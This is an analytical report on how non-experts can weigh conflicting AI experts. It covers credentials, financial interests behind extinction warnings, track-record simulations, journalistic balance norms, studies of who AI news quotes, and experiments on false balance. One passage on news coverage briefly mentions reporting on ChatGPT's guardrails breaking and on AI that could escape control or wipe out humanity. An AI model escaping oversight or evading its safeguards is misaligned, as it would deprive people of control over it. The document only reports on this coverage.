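Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed in 2011 that laypeople rank experts on this basis, with a doctorate above a master's degree, an active researcher above someone who only holds a doctorate, and the winners of major awards near the top. The ranking would exclude many people who talk about AI on television, but it would not help a layperson choose between Hinton and LeCun, who share the Turing Award.

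It is also unclear what expertise the award certifies. Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field rely on their own assessment to judge questions in another. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for example, usually lacks the competence to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe involves computer science, but also companies, governments and war. Even expertise in computer science does not guarantee familiarity with AI safety, since Field found that most of the machine learning researchers he surveyed barely knew some of its basic ideas.

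Ball finds trespassing on both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts, and Hinton has both a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award. But Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that, Ball writes, dismay cognitive scientists. Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which dismays drug developers too. Ball and Pinker are outsiders to AI research, so a strict rule against trespassing would also exclude them. It seems better to ask which part of a claim an expert's credential covers. Hinton's and LeCun's awards are good grounds for listening to them on how a neural network learns, but much weaker grounds for accepting their forecasts of how society will cope with AI.

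### Whose interest a warning serves

Goldman advises trusting an expert who has no reason to lie over one who does. Interests can also distort the judgment of sincere experts. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers may have been biased, or the companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of drugs they expected to do well. In the second case, the published record would mislead even if every researcher were honest.

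Critics of the AI industry apply this cue to warnings of extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI companies benefit when people believe that AI could wipe out humanity.
2. That benefit explains why people in the companies say so, or why they believe it.
3. The worry among other experts comes from the companies as well.
4. The public should therefore discount the warnings.

Several writers have described how AI companies might benefit from such warnings. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, and suggests that customers will assume a technology able to end civilization can also handle their work email. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, presents the warnings as a demand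 for unprecedented investment and a distraction from the damage AI is already doing. Ball cites a similar suggestion by Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, that talk of extinction may act as a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it to. According to Alexander, the most popular version of the argument is that the companies want regulatory capture, the motive David Sacks alleged.

Alexander replies that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that convinces a government its product may kill everyone risks having the product banned. Serazio's own research also gives a reason to doubt the first step. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI organizing book clubs and writing children's fan letters. The companies evidently don't use extinction to sell AI to consumers. They might still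 use it to attract investors, who want to hear how powerful the technology will become.

Alexander's best evidence concerns the second step. In October 2013 Dario Amodei took part in a discussion, published as a 62-page record, about how to deal with the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped competing developers could be brought to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's commercial interest cannot have created a belief he held before the company existed. Others have risked or lost money over their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

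This refutes the theory that the warnings are simply a lie, but the more careful critics never claimed they were. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". A sincere, long-held belief can also get more publicity when publicity is profitable. Testing that would require comparing the timing of the companies' warnings with that of their fundraising and lobbying. Serazio's own chronology counts somewhat against this explanation, because he notes that very similar warnings appeared in the March 2023 open letter, before hundreds of billions of dollars of the investment had arrived.

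Selection by belief is a subtler problem. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful have more reason to found an AI company, or to study AI's dangers, than people who think it is a dead end. The staff may then be sincere and unanimous without having learned anything on the job that outsiders don't know. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of people who chose to work on AI risk with surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but this does not show that most philosophers do, since believers are more likely to take up the subject. If a company attracts believers whether or not their belief is true, their agreement multiplies the odds in the earlier calculation by a number close to 1.

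Selection does not make the belief false, and it is unclear which way it skews staff opinion. The people most afraid of AI may refuse to work at a company that builds it, or may quit, as Coxon did. That would leave the remaining staff less worried than the people who know the technology best.

On the third step, Alexander cites Hinton and Bengio alongside the Expert Survey, and together they show that the worry extends well beyond the companies' employees. His claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company staff goes further than this evidence, because the survey figures he gives do not compare the two groups. Hinton no longer draws a salary from Google, but he worked there until 2023 and may still hold views he absorbed there.

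In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry's influence extends far beyond the people it pays. He writes that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the whole debate and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. If so, academics and journalists could repeat the industry's story without being paid to. But Ball also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings. Neither man was selling AI, and the book came out before OpenAI existed. People outside the industry therefore did much to create the story of extinction, though the industry may have amplified it.

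Even a reader who accepts the first three steps should be careful with the fourth. Discounting a statement means treating it as no evidence, which leaves the odds unchanged rather than making the opposite more likely. The interest cue therefore doesn't support concluding that AI is harmless because Anthropic profits from calling it dangerous.

People who play down the danger have interests too. Alexander values LeCun's company at $3 billion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the theory that fear of AI is a "psyop", and that they have their own motives for wanting AI left unregulated. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups also warn of the danger. Since both camps have money behind them, the cue favors neither. It still helps in judging individuals, because someone who gives up a lot to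 speak out is probably sincere, though not necessarily right.

### Track records and early luck

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He gives the example of an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether the prediction is correct, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether the eclipse happens. If someone keeps making predictions that novices can later confirm, novices can infer that the person knows something about the subject, even if they never learn how the predictions were made.

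Non-experts can check some predictions about AI against what later happens. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on many subjects, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025, and people could learn this without understanding the mathematics. Nobody could check a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward. A good record of predicting AI capabilities also may not carry over to judgments about danger.

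Novices seldom know an expert's full record. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang tested whether the problem of deciding which experts to trust would disappear if everyone knew these records. Huang simulated a community of scientists who try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. The possible answers run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, with some error. They then blend their revised opinion with the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. The scientists differ in how large their errors are, how much weight they give their own evidence and how many colleagues they consult.

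A record is the average score of a scientist's past predictions. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.3 scores 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 0.91 if it lands tails. Everybody can see everybody's record.

Huang first had the scientists rank their colleagues but form opinions only from their own tosses. On average, over 600 runs of 100 tosses each, the most highly regarded scientists were soon the most accurate. Huang then let the scientists adopt the views of those they ranked highly. The community became less accurate, and reputation became a much poorer guide to who was right, because a few scientists had done well early on by luck and the others had moved toward their views.

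More tosses did not fix this, because by then the opinions were too similar to distinguish by their records. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist says 70% while another says 72%. The second scientist is wrong but scores better on the 70% of tosses that land heads. The first scientist's average advantage is only 0.0004 per toss.

Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and a little when half of them chose whom to consult at random. A similar model by other researchers, in which scientists learn only slowly whom to consult, gives a much more favorable result, so the danger seems to come from following successful scientists too quickly.

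The simulation concerns scientists who judge one another, and real research is more varied than tossing a coin. Still, it shows policymakers that trusting whoever the experts respect can fail even when the experts are honest and well informed. AI forecasters have short track records, and a successful one quickly gains followers. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario describing AI's development up to 2026, and it has held up surprisingly well. That counts in his favor, especially since a detailed scenario is harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no question. But people who adopt his next forecast because of the last one are not further evidence for it. Huang's better remedy is to wait, but those who expect superintelligence within a few years say there is no time for that.

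### Whether the tests work in a non-expert's hands

Anderson is the most confident that laypeople can judge between experts. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023), she argues that someone with internet access and basic research skills can reliably judge the dispute over human-caused climate change. Such a person can discover, for example, that those who deny the science avoid peer review (checking by other specialists before publication) and do not respond rationally to criticism. She thinks people go wrong because they are not inclined to use these tests, and her proposed remedies include more discussion across party lines.

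Levy, writing in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, agrees that these are the right tests and that people already use them. But he argues that novices can't use them reliably in a persistent dispute, because each test requires answering a question that only an expert can answer. For example, counting experts requires knowing whether they are independent. Scientists constantly rely on one another, often for good reasons, as when a biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. A novice doesn't know the field well enough to distinguish healthy reliance from herd behavior.

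A novice also has trouble judging experts by their financial interests. People who deny climate change accept industry money, and climate scientists depend on grants. Levy has no doubt which group is more reliable, but a novice who is unsure cannot decide between them by noting that both receive money. Track records help only if people agree on what counts as success, and economists, for example, still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality.

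Levy argues that people actually judge experts by extending the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust its fellows, and both will have "checked the credentials". Such tests work for people who already trust the right institutions. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo similarly object that Goldman assumes a competent, unbiased novice, while real novices vary a great deal.

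Anderson's example carries over poorly to AI. In the climate dispute, people who apply her tests find a large body of specialists who agree. In AI, the tests would identify people who refuse to answer criticism, but Hinton and LeCun would both pass. Levy's alternative, to trust well, has the same problem, because no institution that the public could simply trust has an agreed position on when AGI will arrive.

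Levy's objection is also stronger against some tests than others. He is surely right that weighing two sets of interests takes knowledge most people lack. He also argues that if track records could settle a dispute, people would have used them already. That may be true of climate change, where the argument is decades old, but in AI, new results that anyone can read about arrive every few months, so a track record that was uninformative last year may be worth consulting now. Goldman's standard was also modest, since a novice needs less support to move from even odds to 60% than to decide which expert is right.

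Thomas and Buckmaster concede that each of their five questions has problems, and recommend using them together. This helps only if the answers are independent, just as consulting several experts helps only if their judgments are independent. For example, a famous laboratory director's prizes, admirers and reputation for foresight may all stem from one early discovery, so a policymaker who treats them as three separate pieces of evidence would be counting the same discovery three times.

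Levy would rather improve the signals novices use to judge experts than train the novices. As trade spread beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer judge a seller by personal reputation, and trade associations and stock exchanges developed partly to solve this problem. He thinks expert claims urgently need similar institutions, so that the signals people already use match reliability more closely. He admits this will be hard without giving too much power to governments or companies.

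### Believing neither side entirely

A policymaker can accept some claims from different experts instead of adopting one expert's whole view. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers what would still be true if the skeptics are mostly right. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", the view that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterward.

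Williams leans toward what he calls responsible skepticism of these claims. A responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and acknowledges the abilities AI systems have already shown, but doesn't predict with confidence that progress is about to stop or assume that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce. This skepticism starts from the general rule that extraordinary events are rare and claims about them need extraordinary evidence. The rule applies here because the superintelligence perspective predicts the fastest transformation in history.

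But Williams knows of no decisive skeptical argument, so the skeptic has to admit that the other side may be right. He bases this on several of Goldman's cues, including that well-informed people take the other side's view seriously and that some of them have a better forecasting record. He also relies on direct evidence from software tasks, whose length is measured by how long they take skilled people. The length of the tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

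Williams adds that the best skeptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They imply that AI will take over AI research more slowly and change society more gradually than the believers expect, but not that AI is developing in a different direction. A policymaker can act on that expected direction without deciding between Hinton and LeCun.

Agreeing with Williams about the direction may not be enough to act on, however. A government that expects a transformation over thirty years can wait for evidence and adjust its schools and labor laws as it goes, while one that expects it within three years may need emergency powers over a handful of companies.

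## Whom the news quotes about AI, and how it presents disagreement

Few officials, and fewer voters, ever get to question Hinton or LeCun in person. Most read a quotation or watch a clip, so journalists choose which experts they compare and how evenly matched those experts look.

### Why reporters quote both sides

Under the balance norm, reporters should present the views of legitimate spokespeople on each side of a significant dispute and give both sides roughly equal attention. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, take this definition from the political scientist Robert Entman. They also quote a blunter account, that reporters often use balance as "a surrogate for validity checks" because even trained science writers lack both the time and the expertise to test what a scientist says.

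*Special Interests and the Media*, by the economist Jesse Shapiro (2014), retells an example that the sociologist Gaye Tuchman used in 1972 to explain why reporters quote both sides. A senator claims that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in some type of missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, and perhaps not at all. But the secretary of defense says the claim is false, and the reporter can print both statements. The story then accurately reports who said what, whoever is right about the missile. A technology reporter covering a forecast of AGI by 2030 can't check it before the deadline either, but can quote an expert who disagrees.

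Balance also protects reporters' reputations. According to the historian Michael Schudson, whom Shapiro cites, objectivity became the central rule of American journalism in the 1920s, when the public relations industry was growing and reporters wanted to show their independence. The New York Times took the rule so far that until 1979 it routinely quoted tobacco industry representatives on whether smoking causes cancer. In a survey published in 1993, American journalists were nearly twice as likely as German ones to say that objectivity means expressing each side's position fairly. German journalists most often said it means going beyond both sides' statements to the hard facts.

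### The climate precedent

Boykoff and Boykoff tested how the norm affected coverage of global warming. They sampled 636 news stories, excluding opinion pieces, published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. In 340 of the stories, the journalist addressed whether humans were contributing to the warming.

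| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Gave both views but stressed the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Gave both views but stressed doubt about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 5.88% |

By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for the United Nations, had repeatedly found a human influence. Most of the stories therefore made the field look evenly split when it was not, which is known as false balance. About a third used weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the journalist reports both sides and says which one most of the evidence supports. In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution, but balanced coverage became the norm from 1990, when a small group of skeptical spokespeople became prominent.

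Boykoff and Boykoff then coded what the stories said about action. They classed 78.20% as balanced between urgent, mandatory measures and cautious, voluntary ones, and counted this as bias too. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the false balance about the science was real, but objects that the study conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is sound. Scientists can establish that burning coal warms the planet, but whether to tax or ban it also depends on costs and values, so a reporter has good reason to give several sides of that argument. The 53% figure is therefore much better evidence of faulty coverage than the 78% figure.

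The BBC changed its rules after criticism of this kind. Under its 2010 guidelines, minority views need not receive the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but this rule works only where a consensus exists.

### How interest groups can use the norm

Some of the climate skeptics had help reaching reporters. In 1998 a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit and train five independent scientists to talk to the media. One measure of success was the share of articles raising doubts about climate science. Shapiro modeled such campaigns mathematically to find out when they mislead the public and when they do no harm.

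The model has a voter, a journalist, two opposed interest groups and many honest experts. The voter chooses a policy anywhere from 0 to 1. The right policy is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the voter's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the right one. A voter with no further information does best to choose 1/2, and loses 1/4.

Either the experts all agree and are right, or they are evenly split between the right and wrong answers. If γ is the chance that a randomly chosen expert is right, the chance that they all agree is 2γ − 1.

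1. Each group sees how the experts divide and decides whether to pay for an advocate with credentials. If the experts are split, an advocate costs c/2. If they all oppose the group, it has to make a non-expert look like an expert, which costs a larger amount, C. A group that all the experts agree with gets an advocate free.
2. The journalist calls one expert at random, and then calls the group that dislikes the answer.
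3. If that group has an advocate, the journalist reports both views. If it has none, the journalist reports only the first expert.
4. The voter reads the story and chooses a policy.

Both costs are measured relative to what the group stands to gain, so they fall as the stakes rise. When c is at most 1/2 and C is at least 1/2, the groups can settle into paying for advocates only when experts are split. Two-sided stories then appear only when experts really disagree, so the voter can infer the state of expert opinion from the news. The groups' spending helps the voter in this case because the journalist doesn't have to survey the whole field.

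When C is below 1/2, each group can benefit from having an advocate whatever the experts think. If both groups have one, every story presents two sides and the voter learns nothing from it. This outcome is unavoidable if c is also below γ − 1/2, which is how far a single unanswered expert moves the voter's choice. An unanswered expert is more persuasive on subjects where experts agree more often, so a group gains more by supplying someone to answer. Balanced reporting is therefore least informative where the stakes are high and experts usually agree.

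Shapiro's formulas give the voter's average loss for any γ. The table applies them to two imaginary subjects.

| What the voter learns from the news | Experts agree 90% of the time (γ = 0.95) | Experts agree 20% of the time (γ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every story has two sides | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The view of one random expert | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| How the experts divide | 0.025 | 0.20 |

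On the first subject, which resembles climate change, uninformative balance greatly increases the voter's loss. The second subject is closer to AI. Even a perfect account of expert opinion would remove only a fifth of the voter's loss there, because the experts mostly don't know the answer either.

Journalists in Shapiro's model take no money from anyone. Shapiro assumes that a few of them secretly favor one side and, when they like what the first source says, don't call a source on the other side. The other journalists therefore call both sides to show that they are neutral, even when readers learn nothing from the resulting stories.

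Turing Award winners are available for both sides of the AI debate, so nobody has to pass off a non-expert as an expert to find a second opinion. A two-sided story accurately conveys that experts disagree. But so much money is at stake that companies and campaigners would probably supply articulate experts even if the field were nearly unanimous. Readers can't tell how divided the field is from seeing two experts quoted, and have to look at surveys instead. The model also allows only for unanimity or an even split, so it can't represent a lopsided division like the one AAAI found on scaling.

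### Who gets quoted about AI

The best-known study of AI coverage, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), is now mainly of historical interest. It analyzed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

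A follow-up study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, listed the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each one up to September 2019. The ten most mentioned scholars received 77% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country had none. The study found no statistical relationship between scholars' academic citations and how often the news mentioned them.

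Ties to industry were the best predictor of attention. The 16% of scholars with such ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Companies' large press offices may explain part of this, but companies also like to hire academics who are already famous, so the fame may have come before the ties.

The British reporters the researchers interviewed gave more ordinary reasons for calling the same people. One said journalists who find somebody with "a plausible manner" stick with that person for too long. Another admitted to reworking quotations from other outlets' articles. A reader who follows Goldman's suggestion to count experts may therefore count the same professor several times.

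The evidence from after ChatGPT's release is thinner. Hanna Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from the companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that it typically portrayed academics and campaigners as skeptics or contrarians regardless of what they said. Barakat doesn't report how many articles were in the sample or how often the newspaper portrayed people this way, so the 67% is a rough indication for one newspaper over three months.

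If reporters treat company staff as the authorities on what AI can do, they could mislead readers, particularly about scaling, by making university researchers' doubts look like dissent from the expert view. In AAAI's survey, where most respondents came from universities, the majority doubted scaling.

### Industry-led, yet cautious

Two other groups of researchers studied news coverage and concluded that it did not hype AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, such as whether it dwelt more on benefits or costs, and they usually agreed closely.

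Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained no grand promises. The few that appeared tended to be a sentence or two from someone developing the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common, and 53% of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. The articles hardly ever used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and when they did, usually criticized them.

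João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their main finding as "open-ended technological inevitability". Journalists in all three countries wrote as though AI was certain to transform society but nobody could say how. They compared it to nuclear weapons and climate change, and portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães still blames journalists for serving the interests of big technology companies, because readers who think AI is inevitable won't ask whether to have it.

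These findings seem to contradict the picture of an industry-led debate, but the researchers were counting different things.

| Study | Coverage | What the researchers looked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | What prompted the article, and where its sources worked | Nearly 60% about industry products and initiatives; a third of sources from industry |
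| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | Where the people quoted worked | 67% in commercial technology |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | Benefits, costs and extravagant language | Cautious, with more disappointment than hype |
| Magalhães and Smit | Three newspapers in three countries, June 2020–September 2023 | Recurring ideas about AI | AI inevitable, its course uncertain |

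An article can begin with a company's announcement, quote mostly company staff and still be sober in tone. Vicsek and colleagues found both a reliance on business sources and a sober tone in a sample of 208 articles, 155 of which cited someone from business. Tone also varied with the sources. When everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of the articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when no one cited had a stake. Some of this gap must come from the kind of story, because a report on a product launch naturally quotes the company and describes what the product is good for. Reporters could also be critical without quoting an outside source. In the New York Times, 38% of the articles that cited only interested parties still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

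Researchers also disagree about what hype is. Vicsek and colleagues looked for glowing language together with a rise in coverage. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype to the norms of journalism, the prestige of technical expertise and the promises of the technology elite. By that account, a calm article can still contribute to hype if it treats a company's engineers as the natural authorities.

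The 2018 figure of a third covers six British outlets and the 2024 figure of two-thirds covers a single American newspaper, so they don't show that industry's share of the news doubled. The count of 155 articles measures something different, because an article counts even if it quotes one executive and five critics.

The period in which Vicsek and colleagues found caution also ended five months before the release of ChatGPT. Of the later studies they review, two suggest that journalists then began to emphasize risks more, and one finds that positive coverage still dominated. Coverage of AI in these newspapers rose sharply in 2023. AGI hardly appears in the sample, so the sample can't show how journalists handle a dispute about when AGI will arrive.

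### Which dangers make the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered the period after ChatGPT's release on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted each harm into one of seven categories. Its sorting closely matched the researchers' own on a test sample of 300 harms. The collection leaves out articles behind paywalls, which make up a good deal of what officials read.

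Among articles that described harm, economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 37.3% of the American ones, compared with 44.6% of the South African and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share that described deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category that includes the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, appeared in about a fifth of the American articles. Most of the harms in the coverage therefore don't depend on whether superintelligence is coming.

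That last category combines two nearly opposite complaints, that AI is unreliable and that it may become too capable. Allaham and colleagues noticed that American outlets differed along political lines in which one they covered. Left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as how easily ChatGPT's guardrails break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that could escape control or wipe out humanity. The researchers based this contrast on their reading of examples, not on a count, and strongly right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles. If the pattern holds more widely, Americans who say they worry about "AI safety" may mean different things depending on where they get their news.

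### Whether AI coverage is falsely balanced

None of these studies does for AI what Boykoff and Boykoff did for climate change. Such a study would code how each story divides its attention between scaling optimists and skeptics, then compare the result with surveys of experts. Counting sources by employer doesn't measure this division, because Amodei, LeCun and Zuckerberg would all count as industry sources even though they disagree about both capability and danger. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six main narratives in the English and Spanish news it examines, including "AI versus human" and "technology as business", but none of the six is a dispute among experts.

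Giving two AI experts equal time can be fair on one question and misleading on another. If a program gives ten minutes each to someone who expects scaling to produce AGI and someone who doubts it, it makes what AAAI's figures show to be a majority of about three to one look like a tie. Equal time is about right on whether there is at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, because the Expert Survey found that between 38% and 51% of respondents thought so. It would again understate the majority on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because 77% of Field's respondents agreed that they should.

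A reporter can fix this by giving the survey question along with the result. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, identifies another form of false balance, in which a reporter sets an expert's assessment against the opinion of someone who isn't an expert on the matter. The clips of Altman, Huang and Sanders that the BBC played in September 2026 showed two executives and a senator, and viewers learned little about how AI researchers disagree.

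Even a correct split can mislead viewers who take the two guests to represent the whole range of opinion. Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun puts it at effectively zero. If they are the guests, a viewer who averages their estimates gets about 50%, far above the median answer in the Expert Survey. The two men already have equal time, so the program needs a third guest who thinks disaster is unlikely but far from impossible, as many researchers do. Such people are at a disadvantage because, according to research that Time reviews, one thing journalists look for in an expert is a willingness to state clear opinions.

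Coverage can also treat AI's capability and its danger as one question, much as Boykoff and Boykoff treated the causes of warming and its remedies as one. A producer might invite Hinton as the believer and Marcus as the skeptic, though both want regulation. If the producer bills the program as a debate on "whether to worry about AI", viewers may still conclude that anyone who doubts the technology opposes regulation, or that anyone who fears it believes every forecast.

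Vanessa Schipani, a former fact-checker with a doctorate in philosophy, told Time that "false balance is old news". Journalists learned from covering climate change and tobacco to report the consensus, but Schipani thinks this approach fails for most of the science that governments use, because the evidence is incomplete and experts really do disagree. Schipani thinks reporters should instead find out how each expert responds to contrary evidence and which mistake the expert most wants to avoid. For example, one scientist may fear banning a useful, harmless pesticide while another fears permitting a toxic one, so they disagree about whether the same data is enough proof of harm.

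Reporting why experts disagree would suit AI better than giving them equal time or searching for a consensus. Marcus thinks that even a 5% chance of being wrong about AGI is reason enough to prepare. If an interviewer asked LeCun what probability would be high enough to justify preparing, viewers would learn whether the two men differ about the odds or about how much risk to accept. This kind of reporting would be harder for reporters, though, and equal time became popular partly because it spares them from judging claims they can't check.

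Content analysis can't show how this coverage affects readers. Coders record what is on the page, while a reader may remember only the headline, or already distrust the newspaper. Shapiro found that Americans who read a newspaper every day were 18 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, but hardly more likely to say that there was solid evidence of global warming. We would expect this if readers had learned nothing from balanced stories. But people who choose to read a newspaper differ from other people in many ways, so researchers have to decide who reads which stories to isolate the effect of the coverage.

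## Experiments on balanced reporting and conflicting experts

Experimenters solve this problem by assigning stories to readers at random. Almost all their experiments on balanced reporting use topics on which experts largely agree, such as climate change and vaccines. They can therefore compare readers' beliefs with a correct answer, which nobody yet has for the date of AGI.

### Two comments beside a full count

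Earlier experimenters had given people different versions of a news article and no other information about what experts thought. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether two opposing comments would still mislead people who could see exactly how many experts held each view.

The first experiment in Koehler's *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) used film reviews. Participants recruited online in the United States saw a table for each of ten unnamed films from 2013, showing the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews by critics. The critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had divided over the other five, which were mediocre. One group saw only the tables. A second group also read a line from each film's most positive review and a line from its most negative one, labeled as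 such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score, from 0 to 100, on a website that combines reviews.

The second group distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones in all three versions of the experiment. The last column below shows how much less sharply, in standard deviations.

| Version | People analyzed | Average score given to good films, table only | Average score with two opposing comments | Loss of separation (d) |
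|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 184 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 0.29 |
| Second | 275 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 0.35 |
| Third | 281 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 0.59 |

These changes were small, at most five points out of 100, and scores for the mediocre films moved even less. The loss was largest in the third version, where participants had to rate each comment before scoring the film and so could not skip it. Koehler suspects that the effect is stronger in ordinary news, where the quotations attract attention and the state of expert opinion is in the background.

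The comments had a much larger effect on people's general impression of the critics. At the end of the third version, Koehler asked participants how much the critics tended to agree. Those who saw only the tables gave an average rating of 3.63, while those who saw the same tables and read opposing comments gave 2.53. A further group, who read two moderate comments on each film, gave an average of 4.48, so moderate comments made the critics look more united than the tables alone did.

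Koehler then replaced the critics with economists from a standing panel at leading American universities. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Among the economists, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 86% agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. Support was much lower for the other two statements, on whether automation holds down wages (40%) and whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment (38%). Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

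In one question, participants estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. The percentages imply a chance of about 87% for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% for the minimum wage (0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36²). Koehler combined the answers with two other measures of perceived agreement and found that the comments narrowed the gap between the agreed and the disputed statements. Nearly all the change came from the agreed statements, which seemed more disputed when comments were included. People who had read comments on those statements were also less inclined to say that economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

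The comments made little difference to how people judged the disputed statements, where two opposing comments gave a roughly accurate impression of expert opinion. Experts are also divided on many questions about AI, but not all. The AAAI survey's 76% majority on scaling falls between Koehler's two kinds of statement, and the experiment doesn't show how much a pair of opposing comments would distort people's impression of a majority that size.

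Koehler offers four possible explanations. First, people may fail to allow for how a comment was selected. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew that this one was unusually cruel. Second, two opposing comments may lead people to think of two camps and move toward an even split between them. Third, seeing a conflict may make people feel generally uncertain and so avoid extreme answers. Fourth, the comments may cancel each other out and, as useless information, dilute the effect of the useful table.

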